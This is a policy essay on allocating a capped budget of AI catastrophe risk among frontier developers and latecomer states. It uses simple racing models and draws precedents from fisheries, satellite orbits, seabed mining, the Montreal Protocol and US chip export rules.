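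If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each has the same 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises that chance by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. It also makes disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which costs ε/n on average. The gain and the cost balance when s = µ/(en), so:

risk of disaster = 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en

With more teams, each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting its own safety. The table compares five teams with six at an enmity of 0.5, using the paper's formulas.

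| What each team knows | µ = 2, five teams | µ = 2, six teams | µ = 8, five teams | µ = 8, six teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 20% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 44% | 51% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Everyone's | 45% | 50% | 14% | 17% |

The sixth team usually makes a disaster more likely, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

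These percentages come from a deliberately simple model and aren't forecasts. The race has one winner, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and no regulator limits anyone's risk. But the model does suggest that a newcomer adds risk only if it narrows the gap between the top two teams. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the risk of disaster is 20%. If a newcomer arrives 0.1 behind the leader, the risk rises to 80%, whereas a newcomer in third place doesn't change it. A developer that stays six months behind the frontier may therefore put little pressure on the leaders, while one that draws level, as xAI briefly did, could put a lot on them.

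Leading companies seem to take less care when rivals are close. Anthropic's promise to delay dangerous work depends on having a significant lead. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some cited their competitors. OpenAI did pause training in 2026, but it complained that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other labs kept to comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This is good evidence that competition affects safety, but it doesn't show how much a sixth competitor adds to the pressure from the first five.

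### Who should pay when rivals cut corners?

Suppose five incumbents each hold and use 18 units, and 10 more are in the reserve. A newcomer's own work adds 5 units of risk. Its arrival also makes each incumbent hurry, which raises that incumbent's risk by 1 unit.

| | Units on record | True units |
|---|---|---|
| Five incumbents | 90 | 95 |
| Newcomer | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 100 |
| Room left in the budget | 5 | 0 |

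The newcomer has in effect used 10 units. If the authority gave the remaining 5 to a seventh developer that had the same effect on the other six, the true total would rise to 111, but the recorded total would be only 100.

The authority could correct the record by requiring the first newcomer to hold 10 units. But the incumbents chose to cut corners, and they can stop. If the regulator notices that an incumbent is imposing 19 units of risk with an allowance of 18, it will make that incumbent improve its safeguards or obtain another unit. Requiring the newcomer to cover that unit as well would count the same risk twice.

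Requiring newcomers to hold allowances for their rivals' recklessness would also give incumbents a way to keep them out. If each incumbent responded to the newcomer by adding 2 units of risk instead of 1, the newcomer would need 15 units, more than the whole reserve. Incumbents also put pressure on one another, so it would be odd to hold only the most recent arrival responsible for the race.

If the regulator cannot detect one extra unit at each incumbent, the authority could leave a margin by giving each incumbent 17 units instead of 18. An undetected extra unit would then bring each incumbent back to 18, and the total would stay within 100.

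### One careless developer is enough

In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse. If several people can each take an action alone, and each judges independently whether it is wise, the action happens if even the most optimistic person alone favors it. It therefore happens more often than it should, even if everyone means well.

Suppose a training method actually imposes 20 units of risk, and each developer has an allowance of 10. A developer will use the method only if it estimates the risk at 10 or less, and each has a one-in-three chance of making that mistake. The chance that at least one developer uses the method is 33% with one developer, 87% with five, and 91% with six.

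The sixth developer adds little here, because one of the first five has probably made the mistake already. The curse is therefore a better argument for taking the decision away from individual developers than for charging newcomers extra. A single independent assessor would wrongly approve the method only a third of the time, however many developers there were. But a wrong approval would apply to all of them at once, creating the kind of common cause described above.

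### Are newcomers less careful?

For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 2026. The leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, got the highest grades, though none scored above C+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and the institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

Four of the bottom five companies did not answer the institute's survey, which may partly explain their low grades. The grades also do not simply follow age, since Anthropic came first but is younger than OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Since the previous index, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh, so a company's record when it enters the market could soon be out of date.

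The leading developers don't set a high standard either. Stelling and colleagues found that measures against losing control of AI remained badly underdeveloped across the frameworks they compared, and that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development.

A follower with weaker safeguards can pose less risk than a leader, because leaders tend to have more capable models. Suppose a leader's model would pose 40 units of risk without safeguards, and its safeguards remove three-quarters of that, leaving 10. A follower's model would pose 12 units without safeguards, and its safeguards remove only a quarter, leaving 9. The follower would need a smaller allowance even though it would get a worse grade.

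According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A newcomer short of hardware might be tempted to skip such safeguards. If it did, its assessed risk would be higher and it would already need more units, so requiring extra units because it is new would count the same weakness twice.

### Published models outlast a yearly allowance

A developer that publishes an open-weight model can't recall it. People who have downloaded the weights can copy them, remove the safeguards and keep using the model after the developer has shut down.

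Suppose a newcomer publishes a model that adds 3 units of risk a year for four years, until better defences make it harmless. The newcomer obtains allowances for 3 units in the first year and then shuts down. The model still adds 3 units in each of the next three years, but nobody holds allowances for them. If the newcomer stayed in business and published a similar model every year, it could be adding 12 units a year by the fourth year while holding allowances for only 3.

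The authority could require a developer to obtain units for every year in which a published model is likely to stay dangerous. In this example, the newcomer would need 3 units a year for four years and would have to secure them before publication. The rule should apply to incumbents too, though newcomers would probably pay more under it because many of the developers now catching up publish their models.

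Published models also pose a particular problem for discounts based on marginal risk. Williams and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice appears to let companies compare their security with that of open models. This makes sense for theft, because nobody needs to steal a model when an equally good one is free. But if the same comparison reduced the number of units developers needed, one published model could give every rival a discount that lasted as long as people kept copies of it.

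### Can anyone measure one unit?

All these adjustments assume that a regulator can measure a developer's risk quite precisely. An allowance scheme would depend on AI risk estimates, which Koessler and colleagues called "highly unreliable" in 2024.

The methods for estimating risk are still immature. Campos and colleagues propose breaking each disaster into steps and asking experts to estimate the probability of each, but they accept that putting numbers on everything is difficult. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats safety cases, which are structured arguments about a system's risk, as a goal. It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is hard because AI becomes more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of capability. Even capability is hard to measure. InfoCom reports that perplexity,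 the measure OpenAI prefers, misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

Experience also won't show whether a newcomer's risk matches its allowances. Campos and colleagues convert the American aviation limit into one catastrophic failure per 114,155 plane-years. If 10,000 planes are in the air at any moment, airlines accumulate that much flying in about 11 years, so regulators can learn from the record. A developer whose risk matched its 10 units would cause one catastrophe every 100,000 years on average. Even 50 such developers would together cause one only about every 2,000 years.

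The regulator's errors in estimating the incumbents' risk are likely to be much larger than a reserve of 10 units, and larger still compared with the few units by which a newcomer might affect its rivals. Suppose the estimate for each of the five incumbents is typically wrong by half, or 9 of its 18 units. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the total is √5 × 9, or about 20 units. If they all come from the same faulty method, they add up to 45 units.

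Uncertainty also raises the risk itself. Suppose the regulator thinks an incumbent's project is equally likely to impose 5, 10 or 20 units of risk. Its overall chance of causing a catastrophe is the average, about 12 units. The regulator knows much less about a newcomer's project and thinks it is equally likely to impose 1, 10 or 100 units. The middle estimate is still 10, but the average is 37.

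This is probably the best argument for charging newcomers more. It doesn't require a special rule for them, because the authority can use the average for everyone. A newcomer could also reduce its charge through testing. If tests ruled out the highest figure, the average would fall from 37 units to 5.5. A few good tests could therefore matter more to a newcomer than the size of the reserve, which strengthens the case for publicly funding its first assessment.

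Comparing developers' risks may be easier than measuring each one separately. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers can often make useful comparisons even when absolute probabilities are uncertain. If an incumbent's project holds 18 units and assessors judge a newcomer's project to be half as risky, they could assign the newcomer 9. If every estimate were three times too low, the true total would be 300 units instead of 100. That would be a serious failure of the budget, but the newcomer's share would still be fair. Broad bands of perhaps 5, 10 and 20 units would also reflect the uncertainty better than allowances calculated to a fraction of a unit.

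### What to charge a newcomer

The authority should decide how many units a newcomer needs by the same rule it uses for incumbents, based on its average estimate of the risk from the newcomer's own work. A newcomer would then need more units than an incumbent doing similar work if it had poor safeguards, little test evidence or a plan to publish its model, and fewer if it had a modest model and good safeguards.

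A discount for duplicating existing capabilities would be hard to justify, because it applies to only some dangers and can leave real risk uncounted. A surcharge for provoking rivals would penalize the newcomer for its rivals' conduct. In the worked case, the newcomer should hold allowances for 5 units, and the incumbents should either stop cutting corners or obtain allowances for the other 5.

Applying the same rule to everyone won't make the risk estimates accurate. If assessors can't tell whether a newcomer's project adds 1 unit of risk or 100, they shouldn't admit it based on the middle estimate. Setting minimum safety conditions for drawing on the reserve would protect better than a more elaborate way of calculating how many allowances a project needs.

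## What has been reserved for states that arrive late?

If a treaty set the risk budget, a latecomer state could find that others already held every unit. Unlike a company, it could then refuse to join the treaty and build AI outside the limit. Governments have faced this problem before with ocean fish, satellite positions, seabed minerals and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They offered latecomers anything from permission to join the existing group to a guaranteed share.

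### A fishing club with no fish left

On the high seas, regional organisations set a total catch for each fish stock and divide it among their members. The UN Fish Stocks Agreement (1995) gives any state with a "real interest" in a fishery the right to join the organisation that manages it, on terms that don't discriminate against that state. Only members and states that agree to follow the organisation's rules may fish.

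Article 11 lists what members must consider when they decide how much a new member may catch:

- the state of the stocks and how much fishing already takes place
- the interests and fishing practices of new and existing members
- what each has contributed to conservation, data and research
- the needs of coastal communities that depend mainly on the stocks
- the needs of coastal states whose economies depend overwhelmingly on fishing and other marine life
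- the interests of developing states in the region whose waters contain the same stocks

The article sets no minimum share and doesn't weight the factors, so an organisation could consider all six and still give a newcomer nothing. Existing members will usually do better on research and past fishing, while a poor coastal state will do better on need.

The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) came close to reserving a share for latecomers. In April 1999 its members discussed what counts as a real interest and whether they could find a margin for new requests, according to the *Report of the Working Group on Allocation of Fishing Rights* (1999). Five months later they adopted the *Resolution to Guide the Expectations of Future New Members* (1999), which describes NAFO as an open organisation but warns that its stocks are "fully allocated" for the foreseeable future. New members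 could expect little beyond fisheries that had no quota yet and a shared quota labelled "Others".

New fisheries and shared quotas offer little to a newcomer. The Fish Stocks Agreement requires cautious limits on new fisheries until scientists know enough to assess them, so newcomers get the stocks that are least understood and most tightly restricted. When states share a quota, each one's portion shrinks as more arrive. If an AI authority gave named states 98 units of risk and left two for "Others", ten latecomers would get a fifth of a unit each.

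Even the United States, which joined NAFO only in 1995, had to ask other members for quota they weren't using. NMFS, the US fisheries agency, reported that the government was asking members that hadn't fished their 1999 shrimp allocations to transfer them to American vessels, which were evidently ready to fish.

Several of the stocks NAFO manages had collapsed, and more fishing would have delayed their recovery. That gave members a good reason to keep the total catch low, but it doesn't explain why existing members should keep nearly all of whatever catch is safe.

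Shutting latecomers out can also undermine the limit. The Fish Stocks Agreement binds only the states that join it, and its preamble lists as problems unregulated fishing and owners who re-register vessels in other states to escape controls. A state with no risk allowances could likewise invite AI developers that want to avoid the budget.

### Guaranteed orbits and the race to file

A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over the same spot. Satellites that use the same frequencies need to be about two degrees apart, which leaves room for about 180 positions. States get access to these positions through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency.

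In some frequency bands, the ITU has planned the orbit in advance and guaranteed every member state a position, whether or not it has a satellite, so a latecomer doesn't have to take one from another state. A plan from 1988, for example, gives each state 800 megahertz of spectrum for communications within its own territory. But a satellite that serves one small country rarely earns enough to pay for itself, so many states have never used their positions. Some of the planned broadcasting positions also became less useful while states waited to use them, because other states' satellites caused interference. In 2019 the ITU gave the worst-affected countries priority in applying for replacements.

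In most other bands, states file for the positions they want and the earliest filing has priority. Galeriu (2018), in *“Paper Satellites” and the Free Use of Outer Space*, questions how this can be fair when positions are scarce. The ITU's constitution calls for equitable access and attention to the needs of developing countries, but states that can already launch satellites may occupy the best positions before others are ready.

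In March 1990 Tonga, a Pacific kingdom with about 100,000 people and no satellites, filed for 16 orbital positions, almost 9% of the total. It didn't have to pay or show that it could finance a satellite. *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture* (Van Fossen, 1999) traces the idea to Mats Nilson, an American former chief strategic planner at Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Nilson had noticed that Intelsat wasn't claiming positions over the fast-growing Asia-Pacific region.

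Tonga's exclusive agent was a private company, Tongasat. The king's daughter owned 40% of it, and later 60%, while Nilson and another American each owned 20%. They hoped to rent out each position for $2 million a year, or $32 million for all 16. Intelsat accused Tonga of financial speculation, and Colombia said it was violating the principle of equitable access. Tonga settled for six positions in 1991 and later added three, which made it the sixth-largest claimant in the world.

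An American company, Rimsat, leased positions from Tongasat and filled them with cheap Russian satellites, the first of which began commercial service in 1993. Van Fossen found that customers paid considerably less than they would have in the heavily regulated system. Reselling the right therefore helped competition. But he also found that the venture benefited members of Tonga's ruling elite and contributed little to the country's development, although the state had claimed the positions in the name of ordinary Tongans.

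The ITU tries to prevent hoarding by cancelling filings that nobody uses. For filings made after November 1997, states had five years to bring a position into use and could get two more, according to Satellite Today's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003). Enforcement was weak for a long time. When the ITU pressed states in 2009 to remove unused entries, 145 satellite networks, 45% of those it had investigated, came off the register.

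The ITU is also reluctant to contradict a government. According to Galeriu, Iran reported that a satellite called Zohreh-2 was using its assigned frequencies. The ITU had no proof that the satellite existed and suspected that other satellites had taken turns in its place, but it let the registration stand. An AI authority would have the same difficulty if a state claimed to be using its risk allowances safely and refused to let inspectors look.

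Companies from rich countries still use Tonga's right to file. In October 2023, SpaceX registered plans through Tonga for 29,988 satellites in low orbits (de Selding, *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network, using Kingdom of Tonga as regulatory home*).

### Half of every seabed site

The Law of the Sea Convention treats minerals on the international seabed as the common heritage of humankind, and it contains the most ambitious reserve for latecomers. A developed state that wants to explore for nodules, lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt and other metals, must propose an area large enough for two mines. The International Seabed Authority (2024), which regulates mining there, describes the steps:

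1. The applicant surveys an area of up to 150,000 square kilometres.
2. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and hands over its survey data.
3. The Authority's experts check the estimate and recommend which part the applicant should get.
4. The other part goes into a bank of sites for developing countries and for the Enterprise, the Authority's own planned mining company.

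The applicant makes the two halves but another party chooses between them, so an applicant that made one half worse could end up with it. The reserve also grows whenever a rich state enters, so nobody has to guess its size in advance.

Latecomers receive information as well as territory. Watson Farley & Williams, a law firm that represents two of the mining contractors, describes the aim as priority access to areas with existing geological data. An AI authority could similarly require incumbents to share their safety tests and methods with latecomers. This might help a newcomer more than a few extra units would, because good test results reduce the number of units it needs.

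The rule is weaker for sulphide deposits and cobalt-rich crusts, because applicants found it hard to identify two sites of equal value. They may instead offer the Enterprise a future stake in a joint venture. Every applicant for sulphide deposits has done this, as have three of the four contractors for cobalt-rich crusts.

By 2024, developing countries had taken 502,411 square kilometres, a little over a third of the nodule area that richer applicants had contributed. The sponsoring states were Nauru, Tonga, Kiribati, the Cook Islands, Jamaica, Singapore and China. Singapore is rich, and China had itself contributed sites to the reserve. Together they hold about 26% of the area taken. Two subsidiaries of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, hold another 30% under the sponsorship of Nauru and Tonga. Over half of the area taken has therefore gone to a foreign firm's subsidiaries or to states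 that few people would consider latecomers in need of help.

### How a company came to control two states' sites

Nauru has about 12,000 people and could hardly have afforded to explore the Pacific seabed itself. Sponsorship let Nauru and Tonga earn something from a right they couldn't otherwise have used. Greenpeace International's *Corporate Capture of the Deep Sea* (2026) argues that the company has used their rights to keep the sites for itself.

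The company gained political influence too. In 2021 Nauru invoked a treaty clause on behalf of its contractor that gave the Authority two years to finish its mining rules or face a mining application without them. The Authority missed that deadline, and its council delayed the rules again in July 2026, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

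The company then turned to the United States, which never joined the convention and has its own seabed mining law. In January 2026 an American subsidiary applied for permission to mine 65,000 square kilometres. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) confirms that the area overlaps the Nauru and Tonga sites. If the United States approves, a rich state outside the convention would be letting a company mine seabed reserved for developing countries.

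Nauru and Tonga would still get extra payments under their 2025 agreements if mining starts under a US permit. Greenpeace International puts Nauru's at up to $10 million in the fifth year. The reserve was created for states like these, but in return for the payments, both governments agreed not to oppose the US applications to mine it in any forum, except to defend their own rights or reputation.

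Greenpeace International campaigns for a moratorium on seabed mining, so its account is not neutral, but it quotes the agreements directly. The company says the two contractors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars expecting fair rules. They sued when the Authority began investigating whether they had broken their contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) reports that international judges unanimously ordered the Authority in July to give the contractors due process. The orders cover how the Authority investigates and do not address whether mining under American law would be legal. The Authority also extended the Nauru-sponsored contract that month.

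In November, The Metals Company expected a US decision on its seabed mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

### Extra time under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals that rich countries used in refrigerators and aerosols. Under Article 5, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay its cuts by ten years, as long as it stayed below that level. Producers in other countries could exceed their limits by 10% of their 1986 output, and later by 15%, partly to supply developing countries' "basic domestic needs".

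The original ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person a year was generous. China and India, with about 1.9 billion people between them, could have used 570,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of what the whole world used in 1986. But neither country joined at first, because they also wanted help to pay for substitutes. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund for this, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them another reason to join.

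Rich countries stopped making CFCs for their own use by 1996, except for a few essential purposes, and developing countries stopped by 2010. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the Montreal Protocol. No other precedent here achieved so much, although the different deadlines made cheating easier. Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States in the 1990s from countries where production was still legal. After 2012, scientists noticed an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again after they published their findings.

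An AI authority couldn't safely copy the grace period. If a latecomer imposed 10 units of risk a year outside the budget for ten years, the yearly total would be 110 instead of 100, and the latecomer alone would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe over the decade. Nobody can measure extra AI risk, either, the way scientists can detect illegal CFCs in the air.

The fund is a better example to follow. China and India wanted refrigerators and were willing to give up CFCs once they had help paying for an alternative. Many states may similarly want the medicines, software and growth that AI could bring, without needing to train the most dangerous models themselves.

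### The same failures in a risk budget

Suppose an authority divides 100 units among states. The table shows how the fishing, orbit and seabed failures could recur.

| Failure | What happened before | What could happen with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Closed club | NAFO welcomed new members but had little fish for them | Latecomers may join, but earlier members hold all 100 units |
| Right resold | Tonga leased out its orbital positions | A state with 10 units and no developer rents them to a foreign company |
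| Reserve captured | A Canadian company owns Nauru's and Tonga's contractors | An incumbent with 18 units owns a state's "national" developer and controls 28 |

Renting out units isn't always bad. If a state rents them to a new developer, as Tonga did with Rimsat, competition increases. Renting them to an incumbent brings in income but adds no competitor. Either way, the public benefits only if the money reaches the treasury.

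A limit on resale, like the one Canada used for radio spectrum, wouldn't prevent outside companies from capturing the reserved allowances. The Metals Company didn't need to buy the reserved sites from Nauru or Tonga, because its subsidiaries held the contracts. The authority would have to check who owns and controls a national developer.

A state might need a foreign partner for money, chips and expertise, and an authority that banned all partnerships would leave the poorest states with allowances they couldn't use. A reserve that provides only allowances therefore helps middle-income and rich latecomers most, as the Chinese and Singaporean seabed contracts suggest.

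### When the United States rationed chips by country

The closest thing AI has had to national quotas was an American export rule. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department announced limits on the sale of advanced AI chips. The department wanted to keep the most capable AI in the United States and allied countries, and to stop chips from reaching China through third countries.

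The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained almost entirely shut out. Most of the rest, including India, Poland, Switzerland and Singapore, could each import about 50,000 leading chips of the time over three years. A government could double that limit by signing an agreement with Washington. Small orders didn't count toward the limit, and companies that passed a security review could build larger data centres under separate limits.

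Each capped country had the same basic quota, whatever its size. This amounted to one chip for every 11 people in Malta and one for every 29,000 in India. xAI put about 100,000 similar chips into a single data centre in 2024, so a country that relied on the basic quota would have struggled to support even one leading developer.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It then negotiated with countries separately. In November 2025 it approved sales to two companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia, of up to 35,000 top Nvidia chips each, or their equivalent.

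Withdrawing the quotas helped states with money and good relations with Washington. A poor state without those relations may have been better off with a guaranteed 50,000 chips, although it would probably have struggled to pay for them. Unlike a risk budget, the rule limited latecomers but not the country in the lead. It would be very hard to persuade latecomers to join a treaty that did the same.

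### What proposed AI treaties offer latecomers

Proposals for limiting AI by treaty mostly offer latecomers equal rules or access to technology rather than a share of a total. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, published a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and put large groups of AI chips under international monitoring. The limit is the same for every member, as it is in Miotti's compute cap. A latecomer could train any model that an American company could, but it could not hope to overtake the leaders by training a larger one.

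*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed an organisation that would certify states that regulate AI properly. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified states or to export chips and other inputs to them. Latecomers would join to keep access to trade, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions encouraged states to ratify. This could work even for a state with no developers, but it relies more on what a state would lose by staying out than on anything it would gain by joining.

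Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, considered a more generous institution, in which governments and companies would jointly develop or buy advanced AI and distribute it to societies that lack it. They warned that distributing the technology could also spread its dangers.

Amodei's September 2026 plan starts with companies in democratic countries and leaves coordination with other countries for later. That order may be practical, but a latecomer could find most of the important decisions already made, as new NAFO members did.

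### What latecomer states have asked for

At the United Nations, developing countries have mainly asked for the means to use and build AI. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China and sponsored by more than 140 states, that called for help with computing infrastructure, skills and research. It also called for a non-discriminatory business environment, which China could cite against US export controls.

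Latecomer states have also asked for a say in the rules. In 2024, a UN advisory body found that 118 countries had taken part in none of the seven non-UN international AI initiatives it examined. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue open to every government, but neither can set limits or divide allowances.

India hosted the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi in February and made wider access one of its main themes. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the final declaration. It noted a charter on spreading access to basic AI resources, but the charter is voluntary. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries build skills and get computing power. The American delegation said it rejected global governance of AI, so even a modest shared institution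 would be hard to create.

No group of latecomer states appears to have asked for a reserved share of permitted risk, which isn't surprising because nobody has offered to divide that risk. Some of these states want more than access to other countries' models. India subsidises tens of thousands of chips for its researchers and companies, and the Indian company Sarvam presented its own language models at the summit. India might accept a limit that let Sarvam grow, but it would probably reject one that made the company permanently dependent on American units. A small state without developers might prefer money and cheap access to foreign models.

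### Would reserved units persuade more states to join?

The best practical argument for a state reserve is that a limit fails if important states stay outside it. A state will probably join when what it gains inside is worth at least as much as going alone:

value of allowances + shared benefits ≥ value of going alone − trade lost by staying out

Suppose a latecomer expects to earn $8 billion a year from its own AI industry if it stays outside the treaty, but would lose $2 billion a year in trade. Staying out is then worth $6 billion a year. If membership brings $3 billion in cheap AI services, its allowances must be worth another $3 billion to persuade it to join. The other members could instead double the shared benefits to $6 billion or increase the trade penalty. The Montreal Protocol combined all three approaches, using extra time, money and trade restrictions.

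The calculation assumes that states decide whether to join on commercial grounds. But a state that wants AI for its army, or that distrusts the incumbents, may value independence at far more than $8 billion, and so may want allowances no matter how generous the other benefits are.

The fairness argument is that latecomers share the danger but earn little of the profit. A global catastrophe could kill people in every country, including those that hold no allowances. A latecomer with 1% of the world's population would bear roughly 1% of the expected deaths from the incumbents' 100 units. It has a good claim to something in return, but that doesn't have to be permission to impose risk of its own. Its citizens might benefit more from a lower total of allowances worldwide.

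The case against a state reserve is that it could put dangerous AI in more places. The total risk stays within the budget if the estimates are right, but each additional developer adds another chance that they are wrong. States can also keep inspectors out of military laboratories, and other governments can't fine or close a ministry as they can a company.

A reserve might also tempt states to start projects they would otherwise have skipped, as free carbon allowances tempted firms to build extra plants. If unused units lapse, a government may set up a national developer just to claim them. Similarly, Tonga had no plans for satellites until someone noticed that it could claim orbital positions for free.

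Reserving nothing is also risky. Critics compare a treaty that keeps today's leaders ahead to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five nuclear-armed states and which India never joined. A capable state left out of an AI treaty may build advanced AI outside it, adding its risk to the members' 100 units. Reserved units would bring that risk inside the total. A reserve therefore improves safety when it goes to states that would have built advanced AI anyway, but may reduce safety when it leads other states to start.

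### Sharing the benefits instead

For states that don't intend to build frontier AI, the authority could share what AI produces. It could give them money, computing power or access to finished models. Each has a different effect on risk.

Money adds the least. If the authority auctioned 10 units a year, it would have to sell each one for $300 million to raise the $3 billion Guterres requested. Leading developers might well pay that, given how much they already spend on computing power. But an authority that depended on the income would have a reason to keep selling units even when it should lower the cap.

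Computing power is more useful to a country's own researchers than access to a foreign company's models, but with enough of it they could also train a dangerous model. Access is easier to supervise because the company runs the models on its own computers, where it can monitor use and block attacks. However, it leaves the latecomer dependent on the company and the company's government. A hospital system built on an American model could stop working if the company raised its prices or the US government ordered the company to cut the country off.

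The authority could reduce that danger with a version of the Montreal Protocol's allowance for basic domestic needs. For example, it could keep 10 of the 100 units for developers that agree to serve latecomer states at a low, fixed price for ten years. Unlike the extra CFC production, these units would come out of the total, so overall risk wouldn't rise. The authority would have to check that developers didn't use the units to serve richer customers, since CFCs were also diverted from their intended destinations.

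Promises of future benefits are easy to break. The International Seabed Authority still describes benefit sharing as part of a system for future mining, more than 30 years after the convention came into force. An AI treaty would be more convincing if its payments and access began on the same day as the limits.

Benefit sharing also shouldn't let incumbents buy latecomers out cheaply. A company applying to explore for seabed sulphides decides whether to give up a site or offer a stake in a joint venture, and every applicant has kept the whole site. In an AI treaty, the latecomer should choose between money and allowance units, because Tonga might take the money while India might insist on the units.

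## How large should a reserve be, and who may draw on it?

An authority that keeps a reserve has to decide how large it should be, who may apply, and what happens if it runs out or nobody claims it. The example below uses the same invented budget of 100 units a year and the same five incumbents, over four years. Each newcomer needs 5 units, half as much as the sixth developer needed in the earlier example.

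### How many units to hold back

Suppose newcomers arrive at random, at an average of one every two years. That makes an average of two in four years, but the actual number will vary. If one arrival doesn't make another more likely, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k newcomers when the average is m:

P(k) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ ÷ k!

With an average of two newcomers, the chance that none arrive is 13.5%, that one arrives is 27.1% and that two arrive is 27.1%. These add up to a 68% chance that 10 units will be enough for everyone who arrives.

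As before, the five incumbents share what remains after the reserve is subtracted, instead of holding 20 units each. A US programme for nitrogen oxides also subtracts its reserve first, according to J. J. Keller's *Timing requirements for CSAPR NOX Ozone Season Group 3 allowance allocations*. The last three columns give the chance that the reserve lasts all four years at different rates of arrival.

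| Reserve | Each incumbent holds | One newcomer every four years | One every two years | One every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 92% | 68% | 24% |
| 15 | 17 | 98% | 86% | 43% |
| 20 | 16 | Over 99% | 95% | 63% |

At the middle rate, increasing the reserve from 10 units to 15 takes one more unit from each incumbent and raises the chance by 18 percentage points. Increasing it from 15 to 20 takes another unit from each but adds only nine points, so 15 is a reasonable compromise.

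Most of a reserve this size would sit idle. Newcomers arrive gradually, so on average they would use fewer than 5 of the 15 units over the four years, even if each used its full award immediately. The incumbents would give up the last 5 units every year in case a third newcomer needs them, which may never happen.

Nobody knows the rate of arrival, and this makes a small reserve less reliable. Suppose the authority thinks that averages of one and three newcomers per period are equally likely. The average is still two, but the chance that 20 units are enough falls from 95% to 91%, and the authority would need 25 to get above 95%. Arrivals may also cluster. xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all started in 2023, and a discovery that makes entry cheaper could bring several newcomers at once. The size of each project matters just as much. If newcomers needed 10 units each, a reserve of 15 could serve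 only one, and the chance that it was enough would be 41%.

The authority could also start with 5 units and add 5 each year, which would leave the incumbents with 19, 18, 17 and then 16 units each. At the end of any given year, there would be at least a 91% chance that every newcomer so far had a place. This would withhold an average of 12.5 units instead of 15. However, a fixed reserve of 15 is easier to plan around, because a growing one would cut the incumbents' allowances every January. With a growing reserve, if two newcomers arrived in the first year, one would also have to wait.

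Britain's carbon reserve is a single stock of 20,725,431 allowances for the whole trading period, according to Better Regulation's *New entrants' reserve*. A limit on yearly risk needs a new reserve each year instead.

### Who counts as a newcomer

Emissions schemes usually decide who counts as new by date. A rule proposed by the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection treats a power plant as existing if it began commercial operation before 2010 or 2015, depending on the programme, and as new otherwise. The EU uses the date of a plant's first permit, as *EU ETS New Entrant Reserve (NER)* confirms. Neither test depends on who owns the plant. An incumbent AI developer could therefore pass such a test by registering a new company the day after the authority divided the budget.

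An AI authority should therefore also ask who controls the applicant and where its work came from. It could treat all companies under common control as one developer, and presume that an incumbent controls the applicant if it holds more than, say, 25% of its votes. It should also look for control through contracts, such as a veto over the applicant's plans or exclusive rights to its models.

| Applicant | Can it use the reserve? | Source of its units |
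|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary of an incumbent | No | The parent's 17 units |
| Project that an incumbent spins off | No | Part of the parent's 17 units |
| Start-up founded by an incumbent's former staff | Yes | The reserve |
| Start-up partly funded by an incumbent | Yes, if the funder has no control | The reserve |
| Incumbent entering a new line of work | No | Its own 17 units |

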